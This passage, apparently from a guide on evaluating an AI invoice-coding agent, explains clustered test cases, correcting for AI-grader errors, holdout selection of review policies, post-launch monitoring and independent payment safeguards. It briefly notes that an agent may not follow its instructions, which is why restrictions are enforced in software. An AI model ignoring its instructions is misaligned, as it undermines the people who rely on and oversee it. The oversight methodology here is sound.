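Ten invoices from the same supplier are less informative than ten from different suppliers, because the agent will tend to get them all right or all wrong. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research:

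effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is how strongly results within a group are correlated, from 0 to 1. If 3,000 test invoices come from 120 suppliers, 25 from each, and ρ is 0.1, the test is about as informative as 880 independent cases. If the agent makes no errors, the test then supports a limit of about 0.34%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent cases would support. Kaur describes the correction as an approximation.

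If the company runs the same 300 invoices ten times, it has still tested only 300 invoices, not 3,000. Kaur finds a similar ambiguity between prompts and responses in Anthropic's report on Claude 2, a model from 2023. Anthropic counted 4 problem prompts out of 328, but it had generated five responses to each prompt, so a reader can't work out what share of responses were bad.

An agent's memory creates another kind of dependence between tasks. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats tasks as independent only if each starts in a fresh session. If the invoice agent works through batches in one long session, the company should test whole batches and treat each as a group.

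### When the grader makes mistakes

Someone has to decide whether each test result is right. If a clerk takes four minutes to check an invoice, at a cost of $2, checking 36,000 invoices costs $72,000. A company might reasonably want a language model to grade the results instead, but the model's grading mistakes can be more common than the agent errors it is looking for.

*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets, tested its AI grader on examples with known answers. The grader wrongly flagged a correct example in 1 of 327 verdicts (0.31%) and missed a planted error in 11 of 327 (3.4%). Suppose the invoice company has a grader this good and an agent that gets 0.1% of invoices wrong. In a month of 10,000 invoices, the grader would flag:

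| | Invoices | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 10 | About 10 |
| Correct | 9,990 | About 31 |
| All | 10,000 | About 41 |

The agent's measured error rate would be 0.41%, four times the true rate, and three-quarters of the flags would be false alarms. Even a perfect agent would have a measured error rate of 0.31%, so it would fail a test against a 0.1% limit.

If the company knows the grader's error rates, it can correct for them:

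true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

With the figures above, the formula gives the right answer, 0.1%. But the false-alarm rate is estimated from a single false alarm, so the real rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 1.7%. If the company assumed 0.5%, the formula would give a negative error rate for the agent. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of the four corrected rates for one dataset fell below zero because the correction relied on only three labelled examples.

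The company can remove the false alarms by having a clerk recheck the 41 flagged invoices, which takes less than three hours. This doesn't catch the errors the grader missed, so the company should also plant errors to measure how many it misses. A small test isn't enough for that either. *Grading the Grader* (Zheng and Hsu, 2026) found no false passes among 70 of its AI grader's verdicts on a data-analysis agent, but this is consistent with a rate of up to 4.2%.

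Some AI graders are stricter than people. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an AI grader with human raters on answers to legal questions. People judged 28% of the answers incorrect and the grader 38%, partly because it rejected answers that were right but not detailed enough.

A grader's error rates also depend on what it is grading. In an analysis of web tasks cited by Ameur and colleagues, three AI graders recognised 84% to 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. An agent that takes more steps would therefore get a lower score for the same quality of work. When Ameur and colleagues simulated four agents, correcting every agent's score with the same two error rates left errors of up to 24.5 percentage points.

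The proposed remedy is to have people check a random sample of each agent's results and use the differences between the human and AI verdicts to correct the agent's score. This kept errors in the score below 0.3 points. It is a good default for the coding limit, but a 0.3-point error is far too large for stray payments.

Adding more AI graders may not help, because they can share mistakes. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study that measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two people scored 0.84 with each other, a single AI grader scored 0.57, and a panel of three AI graders scored 0.43.

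### Choosing a review policy and testing it

The tests so far apply to a fixed arrangement of agent and reviewers. The company also has to choose that arrangement, and choosing it on the same cases as the test would make the result look too good. The procedure that Chatrath and colleagues used for their clinical agents, called READY, separates the two in three phases:

1. Run the agent on a set of representative cases and mark every result.
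2. Use half of the cases to find the cheapest review policy that meets the target.
3. Fix that policy and test it on the other half.

The arrangement qualifies only if the 95% lower bound on its success rate is at or above the target. GLM-5.2 needed the least human review of the 16 agents, and its estimated success rate of 76.2% was just above the 76% target. It still failed because its lower bound was 72.5%.

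Chatrath and colleagues also aimed five percentage points above the target in the second phase. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of the policies chosen this way qualified, compared with 46% without the margin. A policy that barely meets the target on the first half probably had some luck that won't carry over to the second half.

The invoice company could run its agent on 6,000 past invoices. Without review, the agent codes about 4% of them wrongly. On the first 3,000, the company looks for the cheapest rule for sending invoices to a clerk that leaves errors in no more than 1.5%. It then applies the rule to the other 3,000 and has clerks review the invoices the rule selects. If 45 errors remain (1.5%), the upper bound on the error rate is 1.9% and the arrangement passes. If 55 remain (1.8%), the upper bound is 2.3% and it fails.

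After a failed test, the company should test any adjusted rule on new invoices, because the original 3,000 would have influenced the adjustment. It receives 10,000 invoices a month, so new ones are easy to find.

### Monitoring after launch

An agent that passed its test can get worse, so the company should keep checking a random sample of its finished work. It can check a larger share of the cases where errors would do the most harm, as long as it corrects for this when it calculates the error rate.

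Suppose 300 of the month's 10,000 invoices have a new bank account or a large amount. The company checks all 300 and a random 200 of the other 9,700. It finds six errors in the first group and two in the second. Each of the 200 ordinary invoices represents 48.5, so the estimate for the month is 6 + 2 × 48.5 = 103 errors, or about 1%, compared with a raw rate of 8 in 500, or 1.6%. The estimate is rough because 97 of the 103 errors are extrapolated from two mistakes.

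Telukunta and colleagues propose an error budget, in which people review more of the agent's work as it uses up its allowed errors. Here too, the company has to scale up the errors it finds in a sample to estimate the total. If it checks a random 500 of 10,000 invoices and finds nine coding errors, the agent has probably used about 180 of its 200 allowed errors, though the true number could be anywhere from about 80 to 340. Because that range is so wide, the company should decide beforehand what result will trigger more review, or managers will be tempted to explain away a bad month.

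Small samples are slow to reveal a change. If the company checks 200 invoices a month and the error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, it should expect four errors a month instead of two. An alarm triggered by five or more errors would go off in about 37% of months at the higher rate, and in about 5% of months if nothing had changed.

Monthly samples are therefore no substitute for retesting after a change to the model, instructions or tools. Chatrath and colleagues match the amount of retesting to the change:

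- If only the target or the cost of review changes, the company can recalculate from the saved results.
- If the marking rules change, it can mark the saved runs again, provided they contain everything the new rules need.
- If the agent, its tools or the mix of cases changes, it has to run the agent again.

The vendor may change the model without telling anyone, so the contract should require notice.

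*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends turning every failure in real use into a permanent test case, and never dropping a failing case just to get a new version through. These debug tests show whether an agent repeats its old mistakes, but its score on them doesn't estimate its error rate on next month's invoices.

### When the limit is too strict to test

The company can't wait three years for 360,000 clean invoices, and the agent will probably change several times in that time. Kaur argues that when a failure is too rare to test for, evaluators should say so and name the other evidence they rely on. For stray payments, the company has two better options than a longer test.

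One option is to take away the agent's power to cause the failure. For example, the agent can prepare payments, but the bank software pays only accounts on an approved list that the agent can't edit. If the agent misreads an account number, the software will almost always reject the payment. The agent could still choose the wrong supplier from the list, but the invoice company would know who received the money and could ask for a refund. Telukunta and colleagues recommend enforcing such restrictions in the software that handles the agent's requests, because the agent may not follow its instructions.

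The other option is an independent safeguard whose reliability the company can measure. Suppose a service checks whether each bank account belongs to the named supplier. The company can't produce the agent's rare mistakes on demand, but it can give the service as many wrong accounts as it likes. If the service rejects all 299 wrong accounts in a test, the company can be 95% confident that the service misses at most 1% of wrong accounts.

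The agent may then make 100 times as many of these errors before the check, or about 830 per million invoices. Testing for that rate takes about 3,600 clean invoices instead of 360,000. Each of the two tests has a 5% chance of passing something that is just at its limit, so the combined confidence is 90%. To get back to 95%, the company needs to test with 368 wrong accounts and about 4,400 clean invoices.

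The calculation works only if the service misses the agent's real mistakes no more often than the planted ones. The service should take the supplier's name from the company's records, not from the agent, because an agent that has picked the wrong supplier will give a name and an account that match, and the service will miss the mistake.
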